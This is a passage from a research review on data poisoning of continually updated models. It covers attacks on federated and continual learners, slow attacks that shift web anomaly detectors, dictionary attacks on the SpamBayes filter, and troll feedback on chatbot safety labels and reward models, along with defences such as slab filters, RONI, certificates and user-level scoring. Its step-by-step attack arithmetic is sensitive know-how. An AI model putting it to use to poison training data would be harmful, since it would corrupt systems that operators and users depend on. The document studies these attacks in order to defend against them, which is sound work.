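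The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which users' devices compute updates to a shared model and send those instead of their data. The model classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. After 20,000 clean updates and 1,000 manipulated ones, a single update on a clean trigger batch reduced its accuracy from 82 to 28 percent. Without the earlier manipulated updates, a directly poisoned batch reduced it only from 83 to 72 percent. The attacker could write the updates itself, subject to a limit on their magnitude.

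The effect was much smaller when Pang and colleagues let the attacker change only the training images, and only by amounts that people would hardly notice. A clean trigger batch that would otherwise have raised accuracy by 0.7 points lowered it by about 4 points after the preparation. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch and kept refining it, accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on how much each image could change. Some slightly larger drops required raising the learner's momentum setting during the attack, which someone who only supplies data can't do. The preparation itself typically lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points, so a sensitive monitor might have detected it.

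In the federated test, limiting the length of each update to 0.1 instead of 10 prevented the collapse and kept accuracy at 81 percent after the trigger batch. This is consistent with the idea of bounded influence, but such a strict limit also slows learning from honest data. The attacker needed to know the current weights and, if the trigger was a genuine batch, what that batch would contain.

### Poisoning one task in a sequence

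Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker with far less knowledge. In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, for example recognizing a few new kinds of object each time. "Exemplar-free" means the learner keeps no examples from earlier tasks. The attacker supplies the data for one task but has no access to the model and doesn't know what the other tasks are.

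The attacker applies an ordinary image distortion, such as blur, without changing the labels. In the "base" attack, it blurs every image in the task. In the "bait" attack, it blurs only the images from half of the classes, so that the model can tell those classes from the others by the blur instead of by what the images show.

In the main test, the model learned 100 kinds of object in six tasks, and the attacker controlled the fourth task, which held a tenth of the data. The model used Learning without Forgetting, a method that discourages changes to its earlier answers. Average accuracy over all tasks fell from 48.8 to 39.1 percent under the base attack and to 39.9 percent under the bait attack. The base attack reduced accuracy on the tasks before the poisoned one from 30.6 to about 17 percent. The bait attack did more damage to later tasks, where accuracy fell from 69.7 to 62.3 percent.

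For comparison, Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on all the data at once. The same blurred images lowered its average accuracy by 10.7 points, slightly more than when the model learned the tasks in sequence, but almost all of the loss fell on the blurred classes. In continual learning, the harm also spread to tasks whose data the attacker never touched. With a different learning method, elastic weight consolidation, average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points.

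The attacker must alter nearly all the images in the targeted classes. Blurring 80 percent of the images in half of the task's classes did much less harm than blurring all the images in those classes. The contamination rate was 5 or 10 percent for the whole stream, but close to 100 percent for the affected classes. When the learner kept 2,000 clean examples from earlier tasks and also trained on them, the damage stayed within the poisoned task.

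Testing the model on held-out data from the same task doesn't reveal the attack, because those images are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues instead measure how much the model's internal activations change during a task and how quickly the change accumulates from layer to layer. They set the threshold using an early task that they assume is clean. If a later task exceeds it, the operator restores the weights from before that task. With the simplest threshold, the method detected 80 percent of base attacks and 60 percent of bait attacks, and raised a false alarm on about 2 percent of clean tasks. These rates come from few cases. The paper describes a test set in which 8 percent of the tasks were poisoned, but its percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack, so the 60 percent for bait attacks probably means 12 out of 20.

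### What the simulated attackers knew

| Source | What the attacker sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The learner and the whole stream, including the future | A limited number of examples, anywhere in the stream |
| Zhang and colleagues | The learner's current weights and past data | Every input, with larger changes costing more |
| Margiotta and colleagues | The learner's current weights and past data | Labels, with larger changes costing more |
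| Pang and colleagues | The learner's current weights and the trigger batch | Images slightly, or whole updates in federated learning |
| Pawlak and colleagues | The data for one task | All the images in that task |

A successful simulated attack proves that the learner isn't safe from an attacker with the same knowledge and access, but a failed one may just have been poorly planned. An operator who had tested only Zhang and colleagues' short-sighted attacker would have concluded that their learners were nearly safe. The all-knowing attacker is useful because its result approximates the most that any attacker could achieve against that learner on that stream.

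These simulations don't measure how likely a real user is to succeed. Wang and Chaudhuri defend their strong assumptions by arguing that a system's security shouldn't rely on secrecy, since attackers can often work out the details. This is a good argument for assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm. It is a weaker argument for assuming that the attacker knows the exact weights of a model that thousands of other people are updating at the same time, and it doesn't apply to the ability to rewrite other people's data. Pawlak and colleagues' results are the most relevant to a company that buys training data from several suppliers, because their attacker doesn't need to know the exact weights or rewrite anyone else's data.

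### Pushing an anomaly detector slowly

An attacker who moves slowly can do without much of this planning. Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a simple detector of the kind that protects web servers in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector turns each request into a list of numbers and keeps the average of past requests, called the centroid. If a new request lies farther than a radius r from the centroid, the detector flags it as an anomaly. Otherwise it accepts the request and uses it to update the centroid.

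An attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. The attacker knows the current centroid and can add requests, but can't alter anyone else's. The best strategy is to send harmless requests that lie on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious one. Each harmless request moves the centroid slightly towards the malicious one, and the edge moves with it. If the malicious request lies three radii from the original centroid, the attacker has to move the centroid two radii to get it accepted.

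If the detector keeps all past data, each new request counts for less than the one before. After the first n requests, i attack requests can move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the detector gives each new request a fixed weight of 1/n, as though it kept only n requests, the centroid moves by i/n radii. The table shows how many requests the attacker needs for n = 1,000 if nobody else sends any.

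| Distance to move the centroid | Unlimited memory | Memory of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

If the detector never forgets data, the number of requests an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to shift it, but the detector also stops adapting to honest changes. Kloft and Laskov tried other rules for forgetting data, including one that removes the stored request most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations, the attack still progressed at a steady rate under this rule, and when each request consisted of many numbers, it was even faster than under the simpler rule.

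Honest traffic slows the attacker down. Suppose a share ν of all requests comes from the attacker and the honest ones average out at the original centroid. When the centroid has moved by D radii, the attacker's requests lie at D + 1 and the honest ones on average at 0, so the next request moves the centroid on average by

(1/n) · (ν(D + 1) − D)

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and on average the centroid moves no farther, however long the attack lasts. This limit, in radii, equals the number of false requests per honest one. It is 0.05 if the attacker supplies 5 percent of the traffic, 0.11 at 10 percent, 0.25 at 20 percent and 1 at 50 percent. To move the centroid by two radii, the attacker must supply two thirds of the traffic. A larger n slows the attack but doesn't change the limit. With n = 1,000 and 10 percent of the traffic coming from the attacker, the centroid moves halfway to the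 limit after about 770 requests, 77 of them the attacker's.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest request, even after the centroid has moved. Kloft and Laskov call the assumption artificial, and it favours the defender. If the honest requests all lie close to the original centroid, for example, the detector will reject them all once the centroid has moved by more than one radius. Nothing then pulls the centroid back, and an attacker with slightly more than half of the traffic can move it anywhere. By then, however, the detector raises an alarm for every honest request. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse an operator who stops the learning when there are too many false alarms, and find that this also severely limits the attack. They report that experiments with real web traffic and real exploits confirmed their bounds.

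### Telling an attack from drift

A detector that adapts to drift also adapts to a patient attacker, because its memory length controls how fast it follows either one. With a memory of n requests, the centroid moves about 63 percent of the way to its new position within n requests of a small shift in honest traffic. An attacker who controls all of the traffic can move it by one radius in the same number of requests. Doubling n halves both speeds, so no value of n slows only the attacker.

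A detector can sometimes distinguish attacks from drift, and so adapt only to drift, if the attacker supplies a minority of the data. Suppose the centroid has moved by 0.25 radii. Either all the honest traffic has shifted by that amount, or an attacker with 20 percent of the traffic has pushed the centroid as far as that share allows. A detector that stores only the centroid can't distinguish these cases. One that stores recent requests can, because in the attack four fifths of the traffic hasn't moved and the rest lies at the edge of the accepted region. But genuine changes often start with a minority too. If a fifth of customers install a new version of an app that sends different requests, the stored data may show the same pattern as the attack.

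If an attacker supplies most or all of the data on a topic, it can send exactly the data that a genuine change would produce. No method that uses only the stream can then tell the two apart. Checking the speed of the change doesn't help either, because the attacker can move no faster than the fastest genuine change the operator wants the model to follow. Limiting how far the model can move each day still forces the attacker to take longer, which gives the operator more time for an inspection.

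Pawlak and colleagues' detector may mistake a genuine change in image quality for an attack. A supplier who switches to a camera with a softer lens would deliver the same kind of blurred images as the attacker in their test. The test doesn't show how often the detector would make this mistake, because all the clean tasks came from one image collection with no genuine change in image quality. If the detector did mistake the new camera for an attack, restoring the old weights would leave the model unable to handle images from that camera.

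Information from outside the stream is more useful. An operator can collect a few examples each day from sources that the attacker doesn't control. If the world has changed, these examples will have shifted too. If they haven't, the movement in the stream is suspicious. For example, if honest requests vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 radii in the direction of the attack, about 23 trusted requests are enough to reliably detect a displacement of 0.25 radii (four times the standard error of their average). Detecting the displacement of 0.05 radii that an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can achieve would take about 520. Attacks on a single topic are harder to detect, because the trusted examples have to be about that topic. If the topic makes up 0.1 percent of the stream, a random daily sample of 520 trusted examples will include one about it only about every second day.

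## Tests of filters against attackers who know them

An attacker who knows a filter's rule can make sure every false example passes it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied how far such an attacker can still move a model. The model is a logistic regression that chooses between two labels and updates after every example. The attacker knows the filter, the step size and the current weights, and adds false examples without altering anyone else's data.

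### Four guards

Each guard permits a certain region of examples and discards everything outside it. The centroid of a class is the average of its inputs.

| Guard | Examples it permits |
|---|---|
| Norm limit | Any input no longer than R, with any label |
| Labelling oracle | Any input no longer than R, with the label that an annotator or a program gives it |
| Distance to centroid | Inputs within a distance τ of the centroid of the class they claim to belong to |
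| Slab | Inputs close to that centroid along the line joining the two centroids, however far away they are in other directions |

The slab guard keeps an example with input x and label y if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two centroids and μ_y is the centroid for label y. The centroid and slab guards also apply the norm limit.

The last two guards need centroids, which Wang and colleagues calculate from an initial collection of clean data that the attacker can't tamper with. All their results for these guards depend on this assumption. Fixed centroids rule out the slow attack on Kloft and Laskov's detector, but they can't follow drift in the data.

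### Which directions a filter leaves open

With labels of +1 and −1, the update for logistic regression is

w ← w + γ · p · yx

where γ is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. Both are positive, so every example moves the weights in the direction of yx, the input multiplied by its label. What matters about a filter is therefore which values of yx it permits.

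Suppose the first number in each input is near 2 for honest positive examples and near −2 for honest negative ones. Multiplying it by the label gives about 2 in both cases, so honest data push the first weight up. An attacker trying to make that weight negative needs examples where this product is negative, such as an input whose first number is −0.3, labelled +1.

Wang and colleagues prove that poisoning is fast if the permitted values of yx include a line that starts at the origin and runs in the direction from the weights learned on honest data to the target weights. They prove it is impossible if all permitted values lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction from the initial weights to the target. Honest examples have to pass the filter too, so the final weights are always the initial ones plus positive multiples of permitted values of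 yx. For instance, if the first number of every permitted yx is positive, no combination of examples can lower the first weight.

The line has to start at the origin because the attacker needs ever shorter steps near the target. If the filter permits only long inputs in the right direction, the attacker may overshoot the target or need many examples. For example, if the attacker wants to raise a single weight from 0.5 to 1 with a step size of 1, one example with an input of about 1.63 is enough. If the only permitted input is 2.5, the first false example takes the weight to 1.06 and later ones raise it further, so it never equals 1. If the only permitted input is 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it is 20, at least 551, because the model is already almost certain about such long inputs and hardly learns from them. "Impossible" here means only that the attacker cannot reach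 the exact target, and most attackers would be satisfied with 1.06.

### Why a norm limit is weak

A norm limit permits short inputs in every direction, so it always fails the test. The attacker chooses each false example to lie in the direction from the current weights to the target. Each example reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed fraction, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

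For example, suppose the current weights have length 1, the target is their exact opposite, the step size is 0.1 and R is 1. According to the proof, each false example removes at least 1.9 percent of the remaining distance. About 160 examples are then enough to bring the model within 0.1 of the target, and each tenfold increase in precision takes about 120 more. Halving R raises the initial number from 160 to about 270, but the filter then discards every honest input longer than 0.5. The attacker adds all these examples after the last honest one, so no honest example pulls the weights back. A cut-off on the length of gradients, like that of van Erven and colleagues, would still let the attacker push the weights in the same directions.

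The strength of a labelling oracle depends on the annotator's mistakes. If the correct label is the sign of the input's first number and the annotator is always right, the first number of yx is never negative, and the attacker can't reverse the first weight. But if the annotator gives +1 to every input whose first number is between −0.1 and 0, the attacker can use examples for which yx lies on a short line from the origin in the negative direction. Poisoning is then fast again, though it takes more examples because each one has to be small.

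### Why the slab does better than distance

A filter based on distance to the centroid fails the test when τ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, which is 2 in the example above. Now suppose each input also contains 100 numbers irrelevant to the label, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest input is then about 10 away from its centroid. A threshold of 2 would discard almost all the honest data, while a threshold of 11 would keep about nine tenths of it but let the attacker add points in any direction from the origin.

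The slab ignores the irrelevant numbers. If it permits a distance of 1.5 along the line between the centroids, it keeps 87 percent of honest examples (assuming a standard deviation of 1 here too) and still excludes the origin. The attacker can't reverse the first weight, but can put almost anything within the norm limit into the other 100 numbers. The proof for the slab therefore doesn't rule out harm through those numbers, such as an attack on one rare kind of input. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on specific inputs to future work.

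### Tests on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested all the guards except the labelling oracle, for which they had no suitable labelling function. In the first set of tests, the attacker added false examples at the end of the stream to reverse the weights learned from clean data.

| Task | Numbers per input | Honest examples | False examples | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 9 | 400 | 80 | 17% |
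| Handwritten 1 or 7 (MNIST) | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Bag or sandal (FashionMNIST) | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Positive or negative film review (IMDB) | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

With loose filters, attacks designed for online learning almost completely reversed the weights in most cases. An attack designed for fixed datasets had little effect because it ignored the order of the examples. The norm limit was the weakest defense and the slab was the strongest, as it could block the reversal while keeping 70 to 80 percent of honest examples. In the cases where the attack was impossible according to the theory, the final models also made few errors on clean test data, so attacks along directions the slab doesn't restrict did little harm in these tests.

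Some attacks failed even though the theory predicted fast poisoning. A tight filter permits only short inputs, so the attacker needed more of them than the budget allowed. When Wang and colleagues raised the step size to 1, attacks succeeded even with these tight filters.

In a second set of tests, the attacker filled a randomly chosen tenth of the positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 examples, knowing only what had come earlier in the stream. Wang and colleagues counted the model's errors on honest examples throughout the stream. The attack did the most damage on the film reviews and the least on the breast cancer data. With weak filters, the error rate on the reviews exceeded the contamination rate. The slab again gave the lowest error rates, even when the attacker filled a fifth of the positions.

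### Why well-separated problems resist

Two constructed cases explain the difference between datasets. Both use a norm limit of 1 as the filter, a step size of 1, and one false example for every ten honest ones.

In the easier problem, the input is either +1 or −1 and its sign is the correct label. A false example can't push a positive weight below −0.5, and a single honest example then makes it positive again. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 percent of the honest examples.

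In the harder problem, there are 10,000 features and each honest example contains just one of them. An honest example therefore corrects one weight, while the attacker can spread a false example over 1,000 features and lower 1,000 weights at once. With more than 99 percent probability, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. Tightening the norm limit would make this worse. Every honest input has a length of exactly 1, so any limit below 1 would discard all of them and leave only the attacker's examples as training data. Rejecting inputs with more than one feature would stop this particular attack without discarding any honest examples.

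### SpamBayes, and two defences from 2008

In an earlier study, correct labels did little to protect SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, from attack. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and SpamBayes trained on every attack message with the correct label of spam.

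SpamBayes gives each word a score:

score = share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter gives a word a higher score the more common it is in spam relative to legitimate messages. It moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores that most strongly indicate either class to label a message legitimate, spam or unsure. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary, and the filter trains on them as spam. For example, a word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of about 0.04. After 101 dictionary messages, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is about 0.67.

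An attack using 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training messages. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together, so a limit on message length would have made the attack harder.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which a company might use to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30 percent of the words correctly, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60 percent of the 20 targeted messages.

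The first of their two defences, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how a message affects training. It trains SpamBayes on 20 messages, once with the suspicious message and once without, compares the results on 50 others, and repeats this five times with different samples. On average, each dictionary message made SpamBayes recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages, while each ordinary spam message reduced the number by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. These tests were small and preliminary, and the attacks were not designed to evade RONI. A spammer who knew the threshold could split the dictionary across more messages, each of which would do less damage.

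RONI couldn't separate focused attacks from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms a future message that isn't in the test sample. Even when similar messages already exist, a small sample will often leave them out. If they make up 0.1 percent of the mail, five samples of 50 messages together have only a 22 percent chance of including one.

The second defence adjusts the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The defence trains the filter on half of the messages and uses the other half to choose new cut-offs. With the new cut-offs, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1 percent of the mail, so users would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

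### A certificate against an attacker who reacts

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a certificate, an upper limit on the damage that any attacker can do under stated assumptions, instead of relying on simulated attacks. The attacker can adapt to everything the learner has done so far, but the contaminated rounds are chosen at random, each with a fixed probability η. False examples must come from a bounded set, which can represent the examples a filter accepts. Honest examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

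The certificate limits the long-run average of a loss that the attacker wants to increase. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ of the weights,

average loss ≤ maximum over w and z of { loss(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w) }

where w is the current weights, z the false example that the attacker would send if selected, and w′ the weights after the update. In the long run, λ neither rises nor falls on average, so its changes cancel out. If the loss plus the expected change in λ can't exceed some number in any single round, the average loss can't exceed that number either.

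Suppose an online estimate of a temperature uses the squared loss with a step size of 0.1. Honest readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker supplies 5 percent of the readings, and a filter limits these to within 5 degrees of the true value. Let λ be 7 times the squared error of the estimate. If the current error is e degrees in either direction, the expression in braces is at most

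−0.33e² + 0.315e + 0.154

which never exceeds 0.229. The average squared error therefore can't exceed 0.229, however cleverly the attacker reacts. Without an attack it would be about 0.053. An attacker who always sends a reading 5 degrees too high already achieves 0.175, so the certificate is at most about 30 percent above the true worst case.

In general, the certificate is exact only if strong duality holds and the calculation uses the best λ. To keep the calculation manageable, Bose and colleagues use only quadratic functions. They calculate the certificate for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, where further approximations can make the limit looser. Their general inequality also covers neural networks, but nobody has yet found a practical way to calculate the certificate for them.

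They tested linear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image collections, with contamination rates of 1 to 5 percent. They also tested a simple reward model, which predicts how people would rate a chatbot's answers, on HelpSteer, a public collection of such ratings. A pretrained network first converted each image or answer into numbers, and the learner used the 30 combinations of those numbers that varied most. Every attack on the image classifiers produced a loss below the certificate, so the true worst-case loss lies between the highest loss any attack caused and the certificate.

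The certificates also help choose the step size and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. For example, Bose and colleagues chose settings for telling 1 from 7 by comparing how different settings affected the certificates and the performance without an attack on other pairs of digits. In the reward model, poorly chosen settings left the learner vulnerable to attack.

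The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the timing. If the false readings in the temperature example come as 50 consecutive readings in every 1,000, each 5 degrees too high, the contamination rate is still 5 percent. But the average squared error is about 1.06, more than four times the certified limit.

### A game between attacker and defender

In continual learning, an attacker may poison several tasks in the sequence. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For each task t, the learner chooses the weights w that minimize

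loss on task t + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1})

The matrix H_t determines how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. The defender chooses H_t to keep the error low over all tasks so far. The attacker knows the current model and data and alters the task's data to make that error as high as possible. An attack is "non-shifted" if its changes to the data average out to zero, and "shifted" otherwise.

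| Tasks poisoned | Size of changes | Kind of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Either | Convergence with a check on consecutive tasks |
| A constant share | Limited | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a special choice of H_t |

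"Unlimited" means the attacker's budget for each poisoned task grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks. The first two rows hold for some learning problems and for every choice of H_t. Against shifted attacks, the obstacle is again that they can look the same as drift. However, a learner that doesn't converge may still have only a small lasting error, as in Chen and colleagues' regression guarantee. The result doesn't cover methods outside this family, such as those that keep examples from earlier tasks.

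A filter that simply rejects large updates can also reject honest corrections. If a poisoned task has moved an estimate from 10 to 15, an honest task that moves it back to 10 looks as suspicious as a new attack. Hu and Duan's check, in the third row, avoids this problem by using the last two updates to calculate how much the data from those two tasks disagree, regardless of what the model had learned before them. If the disagreement is too large, the system restores the weights from before both tasks, because the disagreement doesn't show which one was poisoned.

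For linear regression in which only responses are poisoned and all tasks share the same true weights, they prove that the squared error in the final weights is at most of order

K² / (εT)

where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T the total number and ε the accepted probability of a false alarm at any point. With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 20 for 100 tasks and 0.2 for 10,000, ignoring constants. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to accept a higher threshold, and larger attacks can then go undetected. Halving ε doubles the bound.

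Hu and Duan tested the check on two image collections, each split into 100 tasks, and poisoned ten tasks at random. The check detected every attack. On one collection, where only the last layer of a pretrained network was learning, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that wasn't attacked. Accuracy gave no clear sign of an attack there, but the disagreement score peaked at each one. The bound guarantees little when 10 of 100 tasks are poisoned, so the evidence that the check works on such short sequences is experimental. In its full form, the check needs memory for about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or three trillion for a million weights. Approximating the matrices by their diagonals reduces this to a few million.

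Their defence for the last row makes the model resist change most in the directions where noise would do the most harm. It sped up learning in their tests, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes average to zero. Paid app ratings don't average to zero, because they all favour the same app. If they affect a constant share of tasks, they belong in the first row of the table.

### Honest examples that filters discard

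In the tests by Wang and colleagues, error rates were mostly lowest when the filter discarded 10 or 30 percent of honest examples. Looser filters let the attacker move the model too quickly, and tighter ones slowed learning.

The check on consecutive tasks can also remove honest data. Each alarm discards two tasks, so ten isolated poisoned tasks can make the learner lose ten honest ones as well. A task that contains a genuine change can trigger the same alarm. Nelson and colleagues measured RONI's false alarms only on ordinary spam. They didn't test whether it would reject unusual legitimate mail, such as the first messages about a new project, where false alarms would matter most.

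The filter discards some kinds of honest examples more often than others. Suppose some honest users write positive reviews in an unusual style, so that the first number in their inputs averages 0 instead of 2. The slab in the earlier example keeps 87 percent of ordinary reviews but only 31 percent of theirs. If these users wrote all 100 honest reviews of a café, about 31 would reach the model. An attacker who stays within the slab would then need 32 false reviews for a majority, instead of the 101 needed without the filter.

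## Experiments on choosing which users to learn from

The slab filter examines each review separately. But an operator usually knows which account sent each example, and a user whose last nine labels were sensible has probably given a sensible tenth. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether judging users across many examples works better than judging each example alone. They use "helpers" for users who give feedback in good faith and "trolls" for careless or malicious ones.

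### Helpers and trolls

In SafetyMix, a benchmark by Ju and colleagues, a small language model learns to classify chat messages as safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers on an earlier project wrote the messages, half in ordinary language and half deliberately difficult, for example offensive without any offensive words. For each test, the researchers divided 200 messages among about 20 simulated users. Half the users were trolls, all of one kind. The other half, the helpers, submitted ordinary messages with correct labels.

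| Kind of troll | Their messages | Their labels | No filter | Example filter | User and example filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | – | – | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Ordinary | 80% reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Difficult | 80% reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Both | Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
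| Unsafe | Both | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Difficult and unsafe | Always "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The percentages are error rates on 1,000 correctly labeled ordinary messages, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally. The perfect filter uses information about which labels are false.

The example filter splits the training data into several parts. For each part, it trains a checking model on the others and discards the messages in that part where the model disagrees with the user's label. The user filter counts these disagreements for each user and rejects everything from users whose share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. Used alone, it had an error rate of 23 percent with standard trolls, worse than the example filter, because it also throws away the trolls' correct labels. The combined filter rejects only the worst users and then checks the remaining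 users' messages one by one.

Counting disagreements by user helps because the checking model's errors average out. If the model disagrees with 20 percent of correct labels and 80 percent of false ones, the example filter discards a fifth of the helpers' examples. A rule that rejects anyone with more than five disagreements in ten messages would reject only 0.6 percent of helpers, but 81 percent of standard trolls. This assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly. The rule could still reject a helper who always writes in an unusual style, because the model might disagree with most of that person's labels.

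No method improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls. The helpers in this test submitted no difficult messages, so every difficult unsafe message in the data was labelled "safe", a local contamination rate of 100 percent. The checking model had learned from the same data, and the example filter caught only 12 percent of the false labels. The test messages were all ordinary, so the table doesn't show how the trained models handled difficult ones.

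Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 messages from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. Again, scores that took a user's other messages into account identified poor messages better than scores based on single messages.

### Good behaviour first, or many accounts

The simulated trolls don't plan. They mix correct and false labels at random, and each has one account. Ju and colleagues didn't test trolls who behave well at first or open many accounts, but one of their scoring rules shows what such trolls could gain:

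score = α · (probability the checking model gives to the user's label) + (1 − α) · (average of this probability over the user's other messages)

The filter discards messages that score below a cut-off. Suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5, and the checking model gives a label a probability of 0.2. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the label scores 0.55 and passes. If they average 0.3, it scores 0.25 and fails. The filter therefore accepts one odd message from a helper, but it also accepts false labels on one chosen subject from a troll who first labels a few dozen easy messages correctly.

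If a troll sends ten messages from ten different accounts, the filter can't average over a user's messages and has to judge each one alone. The operator could give new accounts less weight, but this would also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. Ju and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they leave open whether errors would compound or correct themselves if the model kept learning from its users.

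### Decoding trolls who always lie

The checking model works only if most of the labels are correct. When half of the users are standard trolls, 60 percent of the labels are correct. If nine users in ten were standard trolls, only 28 percent would be correct, and the checking model would tend to agree with the trolls and reject the helpers.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) handles this case with a method borrowed from essay marking, where some graders are stricter than others. Several users label each message, and a statistical model called latent class analysis uses only the record of who gave which label, not the text. The model assumes that the messages fall into two groups and that each user has a fixed probability of answering "unsafe" for each group. The calculation starts with a guess at the groups, estimates each user's probabilities from it, uses those to sort the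 messages again, and repeats both steps until the result settles. It then labels the larger group "safe", assuming that a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time.

For example, if four trolls who reverse 95 percent of their labels call a message safe, and one helper who is right 95 percent of the time calls it unsafe, a majority vote would label it safe. But if the model has estimated all five users' habits correctly, each label multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by 19. Together they give odds of about 2.5 million to one that it is unsafe, assuming safe and unsafe messages are equally common.

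Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five randomly assigned users labelling each message. Trolls made up 50 or 90 percent of the users and corrupted 80 or 95 percent of their labels. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label, while "lazy" ones picked a label at random. Helpers made mistakes 5 percent of the time. When 90 percent of the users were diligent trolls who corrupted 95 percent of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the trolls were lazy, at the same percentages, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

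Random errors are harder to handle here than consistent lies, which reverses the usual intuition. In the regression proofs, errors unrelated to the data only slow learning, while errors that follow a plan can bias the result permanently. Those methods don't know who supplied each example. Once a method can estimate each person's habits, a consistent liar is as informative as a helper, because the method can reverse the liar's answers, but it can't decode random answers this way. A lazy troll who picks 95 percent of labels at random is right 52.5 percent of the time, and about 400 such labels carry as much information as one from a helper. With 45 lazy trolls among 50 users, 58 percent of the messages have no helper among their five raters. Random errors still only slow learning, since more labels per message would help, but the number needed is impractical.

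An attacker who knew the model could exploit several of its assumptions. The easiest attack is to answer at random. Another is to have many accounts always give the same label. The model can't estimate the habits of such users, so the operator has to drop them. If nine in ten accounts behave this way, the 200 messages are left with an average of half a label each.

Assuming that the larger group is safe lets an attacker reverse every label at once by making unsafe messages the majority. If 60 of 200 messages are unsafe, adding 81 more unsafe ones is enough. Small batches can cause the same mistake by chance. When 30 percent of messages are unsafe, about 5 percent of batches of ten have an unsafe majority.

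Users could also label honestly on every subject but one. The model assigns each user a single reliability for all subjects, so it would trust their false labels on that one. Assigning raters at random makes this attack harder, because the attacker can't choose which messages to rate. If the attacker controls 10 percent of accounts, they have a majority among the five raters for less than 1 percent of messages. This turns chosen-location corruption into something closer to random-location contamination. However, users must label messages from other people's conversations, about 20 each in the simulation, and Ilagan acknowledges that this raises privacy concerns.

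The simulated users behaved exactly as the statistical model assumes. They had fixed error rates and didn't coordinate on particular messages. Ilagan didn't have the computing resources to run a direct comparison with Ju and colleagues' filters, so the two studies don't establish which approach works better on the same data.

### A model that learns from its own thanked failures

Users can give false feedback without meaning to. A customer whose assistant has failed may say "thanks for trying" and leave, and a system that treats this as approval learns to repeat the failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a single-author preprint with simulated users, studied how such mistakes build up when a model learns every night.

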